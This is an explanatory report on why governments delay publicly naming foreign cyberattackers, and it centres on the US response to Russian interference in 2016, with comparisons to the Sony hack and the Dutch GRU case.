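# Why governments delay naming a foreign attacker: Russia in 2016, Chinese theft of trade secrets, and hostile AI activity

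## How a government comes to name an attacker

Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state, agency or other party carried out an attack. It normally follows technical attribution, in which analysts conclude who was responsible and state how confident they are. The public statement can come days or years later, or never. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia of interfering in its presidential election until October 2016, a month before the vote. It first charged Chinese officers with hacking American companies for trade secrets in 2014, after years of such theft. Governments now face a similar choice when an AI system breaks into computers, whether a state or group is using it or it is acting without a human attacker.

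Governments have only recently begun to publicly name those behind cyberattacks. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, dates the US government's first public accusation to the 2014 charges and finds that, outside armed conflicts, almost no other country made such accusations until 2017. Egloff (2019), in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia*, writes that they went from very rare to regular within five years. Rupp (2024), in *Striking the Right Balance*, counts Russia and China among the states that now make them.

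### Finding out, saying so and responding

A government under attack has to find out who is responsible, decide whether to name the attacker, and decide how to respond. These are separate tasks, and each can be delayed for different reasons.

Identifying an attacker can mean finding the machine that launched the attack, the person at the keyboard, or the state or body that gave the order. Investigators usually begin with internet addresses, domain names and traces of malicious software, and compare them with those from earlier attacks, because hackers reuse their tools. Working hours and language settings offer hints about the person, but hackers can fake them. In 2015 hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" claimed an attack on the French television station TV5Monde and posted Islamic State propaganda on its accounts, but investigators later traced the attack to Russia.

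A state's involvement in an attack is also a matter of degree. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, use a ten-grade scale from the security scholar Jason Healey. At one end, a government's own forces take part in the attack. Further along, the government orders outside hackers to act, encourages them, or knows about them and does nothing to stop them. At the far end, it forbids the attack and helps to stop it. An accusation becomes harder to make and easier to deny as the state's role weakens.

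Eichensehr points out that a state could hold extensive evidence about an attack and still say nothing. A Dutch case shows how long a government can wait between identifying an attacker and naming it. On 13 April 2018 Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The officers also found receipts for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. The government told the public on 4 October, 174 days later. Egloff and Smeets judge that the Dutch had high certainty and risked losing little or no intelligence by going public. Nothing had leaked, so the government could choose when to announce it and coordinate with other countries.

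The government must also decide how to respond. Eichensehr, in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint*, notes that international law permits countermeasures (acts that would otherwise be unlawful) only against the state responsible for the original wrong. A government therefore needs to determine who was responsible before it takes countermeasures, though it does not always need to announce its finding. It does need to name the attacker publicly to condemn it at the United Nations, and a public accusation makes it easier to rally allies.

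### Confidence levels

Intelligence agencies rate their judgements as low, moderate or high confidence, according to the quality of the sources behind them. Roughly, high confidence means good information from several sources, moderate means credible information without enough corroboration, and low means fragmentary or doubtful information. A high-confidence judgement can still be wrong. The rating is also separate from probability, so analysts may think a state probably ordered an attack but have low confidence in that estimate.

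*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) helps to explain why honest analysts give different ratings. It divides the work into a tactical level (how the intruder got in), an operational level (what sort of attack and attacker this was) and a strategic level (who was responsible, and why). Log files and code can often settle the tactical question, but the strategic one requires assumptions and judgement. Uncertainty therefore tends to grow as the analysis moves from the technical to the political, and an agency that is sure about the malware may still be unsure which government was behind it.

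Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that conflicting cultures among the agencies commonly delay public statements, particularly over which confidence level to attach (*Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*). If several agencies must sign one statement, the most cautious of them may well determine how long it takes.

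Identifying an attacker has become technically easier, at least for the United States. In 2010 the deputy secretary of defense, William Lynn, wrote that it might take months, if it was possible at all. Two years later the defense secretary, Leon Panetta, claimed significant advances. By 2015 the director of national intelligence was telling Congress that most hackers could no longer count on hiding their identities. Difficulty identifying the attacker is therefore a weaker explanation for American silence after about 2012 than before.

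### From private warning to sanctions

Official recognition is any formal act by which a government admits that an attack is happening. Its forms differ in how far they commit the government. In rough order of strength:

1. **Private warning to the attacker.** Only the accused hears it. The victim can object and keep the threat of publicity in reserve.
2. **Restricted briefing of legislators.** In the United States the narrowest version goes to the Gang of Eight: the party leaders of both houses of Congress and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees.
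3. **Public warning with no name.** In October 2012 Panetta described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco, which had knocked out 30,000 workstations. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press heard an accusation, but as Rid and Buchanan observe, he never made the link.
4. **Named state.** The government says which country was responsible.
5. **Named agency.** The Dutch announcement of 2018 did this to the GRU. It leaves the accused state less room to blame freelance hackers.
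6. **Indictment.** Prosecutors charge individuals and have to satisfy a grand jury. In 2017 one indicted two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, for directing a breach of 500 million Yahoo accounts.
7. **Sanctions.** An executive order of 2015 lets the US Treasury block the property of people behind significant malicious cyber activity, and its press releases spell out the accusation.

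Eichensehr counts four public forms in American practice: indictments, sanctions, official statements and technical alerts, which give network operators the details they need to defend themselves. An alert may name a state or an agency, so its place on the scale varies. Placing sanctions above indictments is debatable. The argument for it is that charges against officers who will never enter an American court do little more than embarrass their government, whereas sanctions can block property at once. Governments also do not move up the scale one step at a time, as the Sony case shows.

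### Sony Pictures, 2014

In late November 2014 Sony Pictures Entertainment confirmed that attackers had stolen its data and wrecked its systems. Their malware disabled thousands of computers and forced the company to take its whole network offline. A group calling itself the Guardians of Peace claimed responsibility. Stumme (2014) reported in *US accuses North Korea of Sony hack* that the hackers threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, and that Sony cancelled the film's Christmas Day release.

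On Friday 19 December the FBI named the North Korean government as responsible for the attack on Sony. That took between 19 and 28 days, counting from any date in the last ten days of November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation* gives the FBI's reasons. The malware shared lines of code and encryption methods with earlier North Korean programs. Internet addresses written into it had communicated with known North Korean infrastructure, and the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI withheld further evidence to protect its sources, so it did not have to publish everything to name an attacker this quickly. North Korea denied involvement.

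Levine, Thomas and Cloherty (2014), in *Sony Hacking*, called the announcement a "rare, official statement". Sanctions followed, which the Treasury tied partly to the attack. Criminal charges took far longer. Prosecutors filed a complaint against one programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in June 2018 (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). They made it public on 6 September, three years and eight months after the FBI named his government, and PBS reported the charges that day in *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018).

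The government had few reasons to delay that first statement. The damage was already public, the United States had almost no trade with North Korea to protect, and neither American party stood to gain from the attack. The threats against cinemas made retaliation a real worry, but that did not stop the announcement. The investigation was also unusually easy, because Sony called in the FBI within hours and cooperated throughout, and investigators already knew the attackers' tools. The case shows that a government can name an attacker less than a month after an attack, but not how much of the speed came from politics and how much from good evidence.

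### What governments hope to gain and fear to lose

Egloff and Smeets give the fullest list of motives. A government may name an attacker to mark some conduct as unacceptable, to deter the attacker from doing it again, or to cause friction by making the attacker spend time and money replacing exposed tools. Publicity also helps defence. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, said network owners patch a flaw sooner when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Joint statements draw allies together, and a successful case brings credit, and possibly funding, to the agency behind it.

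Naming an attacker may buy a government time without deterring further attacks. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University group that studied what happened to nine hacking groups after exposure. The group concluded that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" if the purpose was to deter similar behaviour, but that the pauses in the hackers' activity counted as success if the purpose was to cause friction.

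The most obvious risk of naming an attacker is losing intelligence. An accusation can reveal how the victim was watching the attacker, who may then change methods or go quiet. It can also disrupt the work of an allied agency tracking the same group. Less obviously, naming can give a group the attention it wants, lead other states to copy a technique that the publicity has shown to matter, or prejudice a later trial. For these reasons, Egloff and Smeets reject the idea that more naming is always better.

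Rid and Buchanan accept the danger to sources but think officials are too secretive. In their view, publishing more detail makes the accusation more credible, lets outside experts test and improve it, and helps other potential victims protect themselves. Eichensehr goes further and wants international law to require governments to give enough evidence for others to check their accusations. That rule would make accusations more trustworthy, but it could give a government with sensitive sources another reason to keep quiet.

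Three pressures might lead a government to delay an accusation even when its evidence is good. **Escalation** is a response by the accused that makes the conflict more harmful than it was before the accusation. Egloff and Smeets warn that an attacker may see a public accusation as more confrontational than the private ones before it. **Partisan damage** is the harm done when the public sees an accusation as helping one side in domestic politics. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed the "heavily politicized environment" first among six constraints on the American response in 2016. **Economic interest** covers the trade, investment and market access that a government or its companies could lose by accusing a partner. A government might instead delay to protect its sources, and it will often cite that reason whether or not it is the main one.

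### Silence, ignorance and doubt

The pressures can explain a government's silence only if it knows whom to accuse, and sometimes it doesn't. Rid and Buchanan note that when an intrusion causes no obvious damage, a company or agency may never pay for a full investigation.

Sometimes the attacker's identity is in doubt. During the attacks that overloaded Estonian websites in 2007, the prime minister said on 2 May that traffic was coming from the servers of Russian state authorities. By 18 May his defence minister was saying that a Russian government role was possible but that there was not enough evidence for it. In this report, silence means that a government knows who the attacker is and does not say so, as the Dutch government did between April and October 2018.

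When a government stays silent, the public may still learn the attacker's name from a company. Eichensehr (2019), in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, finds that companies often accuse attackers faster and in more detail than governments do, and sometimes name attackers whom governments have chosen not to name. A company's accusation weakens the case for official secrecy, since the attacker already knows that someone has detected him. But a government's accusation still carries diplomatic and legal weight that a company's lacks.

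It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is silent because it doubts the evidence or because it fears the consequences of an accusation, since a leader who fears them can always ask the analysts for one more source. Avril Haines, Obama's deputy national security adviser, told the Senate committee that officials in 2016 wanted their finding to be "absolutely solid" because they could not risk having to take any part of it back. A careful analyst with no political worries would have asked for the same thing.

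## What the United States knew and said about Russia in 2016

In September 2015, the FBI warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's national organisation, about Russian hackers. The Obama administration first publicly accused Russia on 7 October 2016. For much of those thirteen months, senior officials either did not know about the attack or misread it. For the last few weeks, they knew enough to accuse Russia of part of it but had not decided whether to do so.

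The main record is volume 3 of the report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. It relies heavily on interviews from 2017 and 2018, when officials were often recalling events a year or more old. Censors also blacked out much of the secret intelligence. Papers declassified in 2025 show what the analysts were writing at the time.

### The first warnings

According to CNN's *2016 Presidential Campaign Hacking Fast Facts*, the FBI told the DNC's help desk in September 2015 that Russian hackers had compromised at least one DNC computer. A technician scanned the system and found nothing suspicious. In November the FBI called again to warn that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia. The FBI contacted the DNC many times in 2015 and 2016, first its technical staff and eventually its leaders.

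The White House seems not to have known about the intrusion into the DNC's network until June 2016. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, Lisa Monaco, the homeland security adviser, and Michael Daniel, the cybersecurity coordinator, all told the Senate committee that they first learned of it from the press that month. The Washington Post ran the story on 14 June. The DNC had taken the story to the paper days after CrowdStrike, a private security firm, helped it clear the intruders from its network. The Senate committee thinks that if the DNC had not gone to the paper, senior officials would probably have found out only when the stolen emails appeared online.

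The only public hint had come on 18 May, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that hackers seemed to be targeting the campaigns' computers. He gave no details. His office then said in a statement that campaigns faced attackers with motives ranging from "philosophical differences to espionage", and referred questions about particular incidents to the FBI. Unlike Panetta's 2012 speech, which had let listeners guess at Iran, Clapper's remark gave no clue to who was responsible.

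The Post story named Russian government hackers, but the administration still saw no reason to make its own accusation. In June, officials correctly attributed the breach to Russia but mistook it for ordinary espionage. The intruders did not appear to have taken financial, donor or personal data, and the Post compared their work to what American spies do to foreign candidates. Daniel thought it was a matter for the FBI and the campaigns. He had precedents in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, when Chinese hackers copied candidates' emails but never published them, according to a 2016 assessment that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025) later declassified.

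### The leaks and the CIA's intelligence

On 15 June, a day after the story, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have hacked the DNC by himself. He posted some of its documents, including a report on Donald Trump, the likely Republican candidate, and a supposed list of donors. He also claimed to have given thousands of files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. He published seven more posts by 14 July. The GRU controlled both this persona and another outlet, DCLeaks.

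Publishing the documents turned the theft into an "active measure", the Russian term for a covert operation to influence another country's politics rather than to collect information. The Senate committee found that even in mid-July neither the intelligence agencies nor the policymakers generally saw it that way. They had seen the technique in early 2014, when the Russians intercepted a phone call about Ukraine between two American diplomats and a recording appeared on YouTube a week later. Yet hardly anyone in the administration had considered that Russia might use the DNC's files in the same way.

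On 22 July WikiLeaks posted about 20,000 DNC emails. Three days later the FBI announced that it was investigating an intrusion at the DNC, but it did not name a suspect.

Officials told the committee that their "wake up" call was intelligence from the CIA, which its director, John Brennan, delivered in person to a small group. The committee's published text does not reveal what the intelligence was. The Washington Post's later reconstruction of the episode appears in The Press Democrat as *Obama's secret struggle to punish Russia for Vladimir Putin's election assault*. In that account, an envelope for President Obama and three aides reached the White House in early August. It held a report, from sources deep inside the Russian government, that Putin had given specific instructions to damage or defeat Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate, and to help elect Trump. Five Republican senators,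 in comments attached to the committee's report, date the wake-up call earlier, to late July.

If the Post's account is right, Obama had intelligence about who ordered the operation and whom it was meant to help about two months before the October statement. Brennan's 2017 testimony to a House committee partly supports this account. He said his briefings to the Gang of Eight had matched the main judgements of the later public report, including that Russia wanted to help Trump. He gave the first briefing on 11 August and the last five on 6 September. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, points out that nobody kept a transcript, so Brennan's claim is hard to check.

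The CIA's report was not yet a finding of the whole government. According to The Press Democrat, other agencies took time to accept the CIA's view.

### What the agencies could agree on by 12 September

An assessment of cyber threats to the election, dated 12 September 2016, is the best evidence of what the intelligence agencies believed before the administration publicly blamed Russia. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, declassified it in July 2025 to support her charge that Obama's officials had manipulated intelligence. Her purpose is a reason to be wary of which documents she chose to release, but analysts wrote this one before anyone knew who would win the election.

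In the assessment, the agencies' confidence varied widely across parts of the Russian operation. They had high confidence that Russian intelligence services were behind the break-ins at the DNC, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (which works to elect Democrats to the House) and several other political targets.

The intelligence agencies disagreed about the leaks. The assessment's main judgement was that the Russian services "probably orchestrated" at least some of them, because of their timing and because Russian intelligence already had the material. The FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had low confidence in this judgement. They thought the leaks looked like something Russia might do, but they lacked the technical details to link the documents posted online to Russian state hackers.

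Analysts did not know who had targeted the states' election systems. Intruders had broken into two state networks and tried to break into at least three more, and the assessment lists the perpetrators as unknown.

Emails that ODNI released with the assessment show that the agencies struggled to settle on wording. On 2 September an FBI analyst asked the drafters to soften a passage because the bureau was "uncomfortable" implying it had definitive information that Russia meant to disrupt the election. A week later an official working on the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, wrote that the agencies seemed to be saying different things in their papers on Russia.

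Two important agencies were still doubtful about the leaks seven weeks after WikiLeaks published the emails. The Press Democrat's description of the Russian operation as a case that "took almost no time to solve" is therefore fair only for the break-ins.

### Two Democrats speak first

In a statement on 16 September, Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, mentioned intrusions into political institutions and voter registration data but did not accuse Russia. Officials who took questions in public that summer tended to reply that attribution was a process the United States took very seriously.

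Six days later, Senator Dianne Feinstein and Representative Adam Schiff, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, went ahead without them and announced that Russian intelligence agencies were making a "serious and concerted effort" to influence the election. In their statement, reproduced in *Feinstein and Schiff Statement on Russian Hacking* (Jurecic, 2016), they wrote that the effort was meant at least to sow doubt about the election's security and might well be meant to influence its outcome. They believed the orders could have come only from very senior levels of the Russian government.

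The Senate committee calls this the first government communication to publicly attribute the activity to Russia. It came 100 days after the Post story, 36 days after Schiff heard the CIA's intelligence, and 16 days after Feinstein did. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Lawmakers accuse Putin of ordering political hacking* noted that the two had gone further than the administration. Even in October, the administration did not name the Russian intelligence agencies, which the two lawmakers had named.

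### Comey's op-ed

James Comey, the FBI's director, also wanted to speak publicly. Rice told the Senate committee that in September he proposed a newspaper article on Russian interference. The Week's *James Comey reportedly wanted to go public* repeats a Newsweek report that the article would probably have gone to The New York Times and included much of the information about Putin that the government released the following January. An unnamed source in IBTimes UK's *FBI director tried to go public with information on Russian interference* said the article would not have revealed whether the FBI was investigating people around Trump.

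Monaco described a narrower article to the committee, one focused on attributing the DNC break-in. Her account is probably the safer one, since she took part in the discussions. Also, the FBI had low confidence in September that Russia was behind the leaks, so its director probably could not have gone much beyond the break-in.

The president's advisers rejected the idea of an op-ed. They thought a formal statement was more suitable and preferred to issue it through Clapper's office, which represented all the intelligence agencies. Monaco added that an op-ed did not fit the FBI's practice of making formal attributions, such as the one in the Sony case.

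By October they had settled on that formal statement, and they wanted the FBI to join it. Comey supported its content and release but would not sign, because he thought it "untimely and probably inappropriate" for the bureau to do so. His deputy, Andrew McCabe, recalled that Comey felt the election was now too close for the disclosure to have its intended effect. The delay had thus created a new reason for silence, and the accusation against Russia lacked the FBI's support, although the bureau had named North Korea as an attacker two years earlier.

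### How the 115 days divide

The administration's statement came 115 days after the Post story, compared with fewer than 30 days in the Sony case. Dividing those 115 days at the WikiLeaks release and the September assessment gives a rough idea of why officials waited.

| Period in 2016 | Days | Main reason for no accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June to 22 July | 38 | Not knowing: officials took the breach for espionage |
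| 22 July to 12 September | 52 | Mixed: the CIA had intelligence on Putin's aims, but the agencies had not agreed a common view |
| 12 September to 7 October | 25 | Choice on the break-ins; continuing doubt about the leaks and the state systems |

The last 25 days are the clearest period of silence in the sense used here, when the government knew the attacker but did not name it. The agencies had a written, high-confidence finding on the break-ins, which the administration did not make public. Johnson told the Senate committee that, as of 1 October, the administration still had not decided whether to attribute the activity to Russia or who would do so. The silence may have lasted longer than 25 days, because analysts could have been sure about the break-ins well before 12 September.

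Rice instead emphasized to the committee that the White House had been pressing the agencies for a "unified, high-confidence conclusion", and that they took longer than it had hoped. Her account fits what the documents show about the leaks. It does not explain why the administration held back the part on which the agencies already agreed, unless it wanted to release everything together.

### The statement of 7 October

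During a meeting in the White House Situation Room, Clapper passed Johnson a note suggesting that they issue a joint statement. The intelligence agencies wrote the first paragraph and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote the second. They produced a hedged statement, meaning one that names an attacker for some acts and uses weaker wording, or none, for others.

DHS and ODNI (2016) stated in their opening sentence that the intelligence community was "confident" that the Russian government had directed the recent compromises of emails from American people and institutions, including political organisations. "Confident" is not one of the three formal confidence ratings. But the September assessment gave much the same finding a rating of high confidence, so the public lost little information through the informal wording.

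DHS and ODNI used weaker wording for the leaks. They called the disclosures through WikiLeaks, DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0 "consistent with the methods and motivations" of Russian efforts, and called the emails "alleged". The FBI and NSA had used almost the same phrase in September to explain their low confidence. The agencies hedged because they did not know whether Russia was behind the leaks, or at least did not agree. The drafters seem to have chosen words that the most doubtful agencies could accept, and set aside the stronger judgement that Russia had probably orchestrated some of the leaks.

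In ODNI's *Intelligence Community suppression of intelligence*, a memo published with the declassified papers, Gabbard's office correctly complained that the October statement left out the two agencies' low confidence. Readers could not tell how divided the agencies were, though the weaker phrase conveyed some of the doubt. Gabbard's office accepted in the same memo that there was evidence that Russia directed the hacking. It also wrongly charged that Clapper and Johnson had suppressed the September finding that hackers could not secretly change the result. In the second paragraph of the October statement, Clapper and Johnson wrote that altering ballot counts or results by cyber attack would be "extremely difficult", even for a foreign state.

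The rest of the first paragraph is more confident than the sentence about the leaks. DHS and ODNI said without qualification that the "thefts and disclosures" were intended to interfere with the election, as though Russia's role in the disclosures were settled. They added that only Russia's "senior-most officials" could have authorised the activity. In September analysts had said only that if Russian services had orchestrated the leaks, they would very likely have sought Putin's approval. The October statement omitted both the condition and Putin's name.

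Some states had found intruders scanning and probing their election systems, mostly from servers that a Russian company operated. DHS and ODNI wrote that they were "not now in a position" to attribute this to the Russian government. This honestly described what they knew, and the caution was justified. By 7 December, according to talking points that ODNI released, the agencies had low-to-moderate confidence that hackers with ties to the Russian government had broken into the Illinois voter database. They thought a criminal was probably responsible for the intrusion in Arizona. If the administration had accused Russia of both intrusions in October, it would probably have been wrong about Arizona.

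Three omissions look more deliberate. The first is that no Russian agency appears in the text, although analysts had judged with high confidence in the September assessment that "Russian intelligence services" carried out the break-ins, and two legislators had already said so publicly. Perhaps analysts could not yet say which service had done what, but the government could have used the general phrase and chose not to.

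The text also does not mention whom Russia wanted to win. Officials gave a motive in October, interference in the election, but left out the beneficiary. HuffPost's *Intelligence Report Concludes That Vladimir Putin Intervened* (2017) incorrectly recalls that they declined to give a motive. The reason for leaving out the beneficiary is harder to classify. The CIA apparently had intelligence about Russia's preference in August, yet the September assessment suggests only that Putin might want to shape American politics or make the election and its winner look illegitimate. To name Trump, officials would have had to go beyond what their analysts had concluded, and they also feared looking partisan.

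Obama chose not to sign the public statement, leaving it to Clapper and Johnson. On the same day, Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written warning from Obama to Putin.

### The news that afternoon

Johnson expected the accusation to lead the newspapers. He told the Senate committee that the United States had never before accused a superpower of meddling in its political system and did not usually speak so bluntly.

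The statement came out at about 3:30 pm, and two other major stories broke within about an hour. At 4:03 pm the Washington Post published the *Access Hollywood* tape, a 2005 recording in which Trump boasted of groping women. About half an hour later, WikiLeaks began to release emails that appeared to come from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign.

The committee describes the public reaction as muted compared with what the administration had expected. The tape is the obvious explanation, but the statement's wording probably contributed. Reporters covering the Podesta emails that evening could quote the government on Russian hacking in general, but it had said only that WikiLeaks' disclosures were "consistent with" Russian-directed efforts.

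### The measures of 29 December

The election took place 32 days later, on 8 November. Officials told the Senate committee that once it was over, they no longer had to worry about Russia interfering with it further. They still did not act until 51 days after the election. John Kerry, the secretary of state, said he did not fully understand why the response came so late in December.

Part of the reason is that departments were protecting their own interests. The State Department expected Russia to expel American diplomats in return. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon disliked naming Russian intelligence bodies in a sanctions order, and the NSA worried that some cyber operations would expose its methods. Evidence was also a problem. The Treasury and other agencies had sanctions packages ready, but the people in them had no known link to the 2016 operation, so Monaco had to ask for targets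 with such a link.

On 29 December, 83 days after the joint statement, the administration announced several measures together:

- **Expulsions.** The State Department gave 35 Russian officials 72 hours to leave and denied Russia access to two compounds, in Maryland and New York. It presented this as a response to the harassment of American diplomats in Russia.
- **Sanctions.** Obama amended his 2015 order on cyber attacks to cover tampering with information in order to interfere with elections. He then sanctioned nine targets: the GRU, the FSB, four GRU officers, including its chief, and three companies that had supported the GRU.
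- **A technical report.** DHS and the FBI published details of the hackers' tools and infrastructure, so that network owners could look for them. It was the first report of its type to attribute cyber activity to a particular country.

The Press Democrat's account calls the package modest. Officials had drawn up the expulsions and closures to punish Russia for other actions, and even people who helped design the sanctions thought them largely symbolic. Obama also approved a covert plan to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure for possible later use, but it was still being planned when he left office.

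December's *Joint DHS, ODNI, FBI Statement on Russian Malicious Cyber Activity* (2016) accused Russia much more strongly than the October announcement had. It named Russia's "civilian and military intelligence services", and this time the FBI signed. It also listed the recent release of stolen information among those services' operations, without the qualifier "consistent with". The evidence on this point had improved. According to the talking points of 7 December, most agencies had moderate confidence that Russia had probably orchestrated at least some of the leaks.

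In much of the rest, DHS, ODNI and the FBI acknowledged that security companies had already published a great deal about the hackers, and endorsed many of the companies' findings in general terms. The Post had reported 198 days earlier that Russian government hackers were in the DNC's network.

### The assessment of 6 January 2017

The question of whom Russia had wanted to win was left open in October, and after the election intelligence officials gave conflicting answers to it in public and in private. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review 2016 ICA on Election Interference* (2025) cites this confusion as the reason Obama ordered a full review on 6 December. Rice told the Senate committee that Obama also wanted a single record for the public, Congress and the next administration.

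Three days later, before work on the review had begun, the Washington Post and the New York Times reported that the agencies had concluded with high confidence that Russia had intervened to help Trump. The CIA review says such leaks risked causing anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears.

The agencies finished in a month. They gave Obama a highly classified memorandum on 30 December, completed a Top Secret version on 5 January and published an unclassified version on 6 January, 91 days after the October statement. HuffPost reported that the unclassified version was 14 pages long and the classified one more than 50.

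The public version included most of what had been missing in October. The agencies concluded that Putin himself had ordered the campaign. Its goals, as quoted by IBTimes UK, were to "undermine public faith in the US democratic process" and to damage Clinton. The agencies also judged that he and his government had developed "a clear preference" for Trump. They identified the GRU as the service behind Guccifer 2.0 and reported that Russia had hacked targets connected with both parties.

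The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Putin had tried to improve Trump's chances, while the NSA had moderate confidence. Russia's preference for Trump has remained the most disputed finding. The 2025 ODNI memo quotes an unnamed officer who had led the September assessment as saying that he or she could not agree with the finding "in good conscience". If the agencies were still not unanimous in January about whom Russia wanted to help, a lack of courage cannot be the only reason the government did not address the question in October.

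The agencies declined to judge whether Russia had affected the election result. The Black Vault's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) reproduces their explanation that they study the intentions and actions of foreign powers and do not analyse American politics or public opinion.

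## The case for holding back

The officials who ran the American response in 2016 defend much of the delay as a deliberate choice. Obama's chief of staff, Denis McDonough, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it was "a decision to not act before the election". The committee grouped the reasons it heard into six constraints: a heavily politicised campaign, fear that a public warning would itself undermine confidence in the election, uncertainty about how far Russia could get into voting systems, incomplete work on attribution, a lack of ready responses, and disagreement over how to treat WikiLeaks. Some of these reasons are much better than others, and several justify delaying punishment better than they justify delaying an accusation.

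### Protect the vote, warn in private, punish later

Monaco recalled that Obama told his staff to protect the integrity of the election "first and foremost", by working with state and local governments to fix weak points in the voting system. By August the vote was also the main thing left to protect. The Press Democrat reports that, according to Obama's closest aides, it was by then too late to keep the stolen emails from WikiLeaks, and Rice told the committee the same.

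From there the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Russia can do worse than it has done, and the government cannot close the gaps in the voting system at once.
2. Punishing or openly confronting Russia before the vote makes it more likely to do worse.
3. A private warning carries less of that risk, because Putin can stop without admitting that he ever started.
4. Punishment loses little by waiting until Russia can no longer disrupt the vote.

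If all four hold, the government should protect the voting systems first, warn Russia privately and punish it after election day. The administration did roughly that, apart from the October statement.

In late summer 2016, DHS was just beginning to understand the threat to state systems, so officials assumed the worst, including that Russia might be able to change votes or vote totals. Johnson recalled in Miller's *Facing a Russian Cyber Attack, Obama Officials Struggled To Respond* (2017) that the list of states whose systems had been scanned looked "rather haphazard", and that he did not know how long the list would be by election day. Monaco worried most about voter registration databases. She expected that if hackers invalidated enough voters, there would be chaos at polling places and possibly unrest in some precincts.

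Monaco's fear was better founded than the fear of altered votes. In testimony printed in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Policy Response to the Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Elections* (2018), Daniel said he and his colleagues thought secret vote-changing was not feasible because the Russians would have had to pick the close precincts months ahead, get into the machines unnoticed, change enough votes to matter but too few to attract attention, and escape any audit. Registration databases, the reporting of vote totals, and the media's reporting on election night were more exposed because they touched the public internet. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that Russian-affiliated hackers could at least have altered or deleted registration data in a small number of states, but did not appear able to change votes or totals. The first step therefore holds, but the danger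 was smaller than some officials feared.

The second step is about provocation. Rice's group discussed punishing Russia before the election even if Russia did nothing more, but decided against it. "We didn't want to preemptively poke the hornet's nest", she told the committee. Brennan said that in a foreign theatre the two sides trade moves as in chess, but here he did not know what the Russians "might stoop to". USNI News' *DNI Clapper Blames Russia for Hacking, Pushing Fake News* (2017) reports that Clapper warned against answering one cyber attack with another because nobody could know the second- and third-order effects. These are mostly fears about sanctions and cyber operations. They count against a public accusation only if the accusation alone would provoke Russia, which needs separate evidence.

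For the third step, the administration gave Moscow at least five direct warnings. Obama delivered the most important one to Putin himself at a summit in Hangzhou on 5 September. He left the consequences vague so that Putin would imagine a range of them. Officials and senators still disagree about whether these warnings worked.

The fourth step looks weakest. Victoria Nuland, then the assistant secretary of state for Europe, testified that officials thought they could deal with Russia more fully after the election, and that whoever won would continue the work. But the CIA's August intelligence indicated that Russia wanted Trump to win. If he did, the plan relied on him to keep punishing Russia for helping him. The delay also weakened the threat. Christina Segal-Knowles, a White House economic official, told the committee that sanctions "relied on psychology to be effective", and that an outgoing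 administration could not promise what the next one would do.

The plan was also difficult in practice because states run American elections, so Washington could protect the voting systems only if state officials accepted its help. On a conference call on 15 August, Johnson told them that DHS knew of no specific or credible threat to the election systems. He also suggested designating these systems as critical infrastructure, which would have given the states priority for federal help with security. Several objected, some because they feared federal interference. In 2019, the Senate Intelligence Committee found in the first volume of its report that the federal alerts of summer and autumn 2016 listed suspicious internet addresses but gave states "no clear reason" to take this threat more seriously than any other.

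On 1 October Johnson counted 21 states that had contacted DHS for help. By 10 October he counted 33, with 29 days left before the election and at least three weeks needed to scan a system and fix any problems. The government publicly accused Russia between the two counts. Congressional leaders had also urged states to use the help in a letter of 28 September, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the accusation. Still, the increase suggests that protecting first and naming later may be the wrong order when the people responsible for protection don't know who the attacker is. A defender of the plan could answer that Johnson should have told state officials more in private. That would have fixed the plan without a public accusation, provided that officials in 50 states kept the secret.

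### Alarming voters and taking sides

McDonough and Rice told the committee they feared doing the Russians' "dirty work for them". If Russia wanted Americans to distrust the election, announcing that it was under attack might help. Brennan told Miller he could imagine concern growing until people wondered whether their votes would count. Some members of Congress shared the worry.

This argument holds only if an official warning would have frightened voters more than Russia could have done without it. That may be true, but the witnesses quoted in the committee's report offer it as a judgement and cite no polls or past cases. The argument is also much stronger for some facts than for others. News that hackers can delete voters from the rolls might well keep people at home, but Russian intelligence stealing a party's emails has no bearing on whether votes will be counted properly. By September,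 the thefts were the part of the operation on which the agencies agreed.

Clapper, who described the fear of "amping it up" to the committee, also told Miller that there would "really be hell to pay" if the election had gone wrong and the public had then learned that the government knew about the Russians and kept quiet. Waiting until after the vote only moves people's doubts from the coming election to the result of the last one. The best argument for waiting anyway is that fear can stop people voting only if it comes before the election. But a government can also reduce that fear by explaining why the count is safe, as DHS did in the second paragraph of the October statement. The risk of alarm is therefore a better reason for careful wording than for silence.

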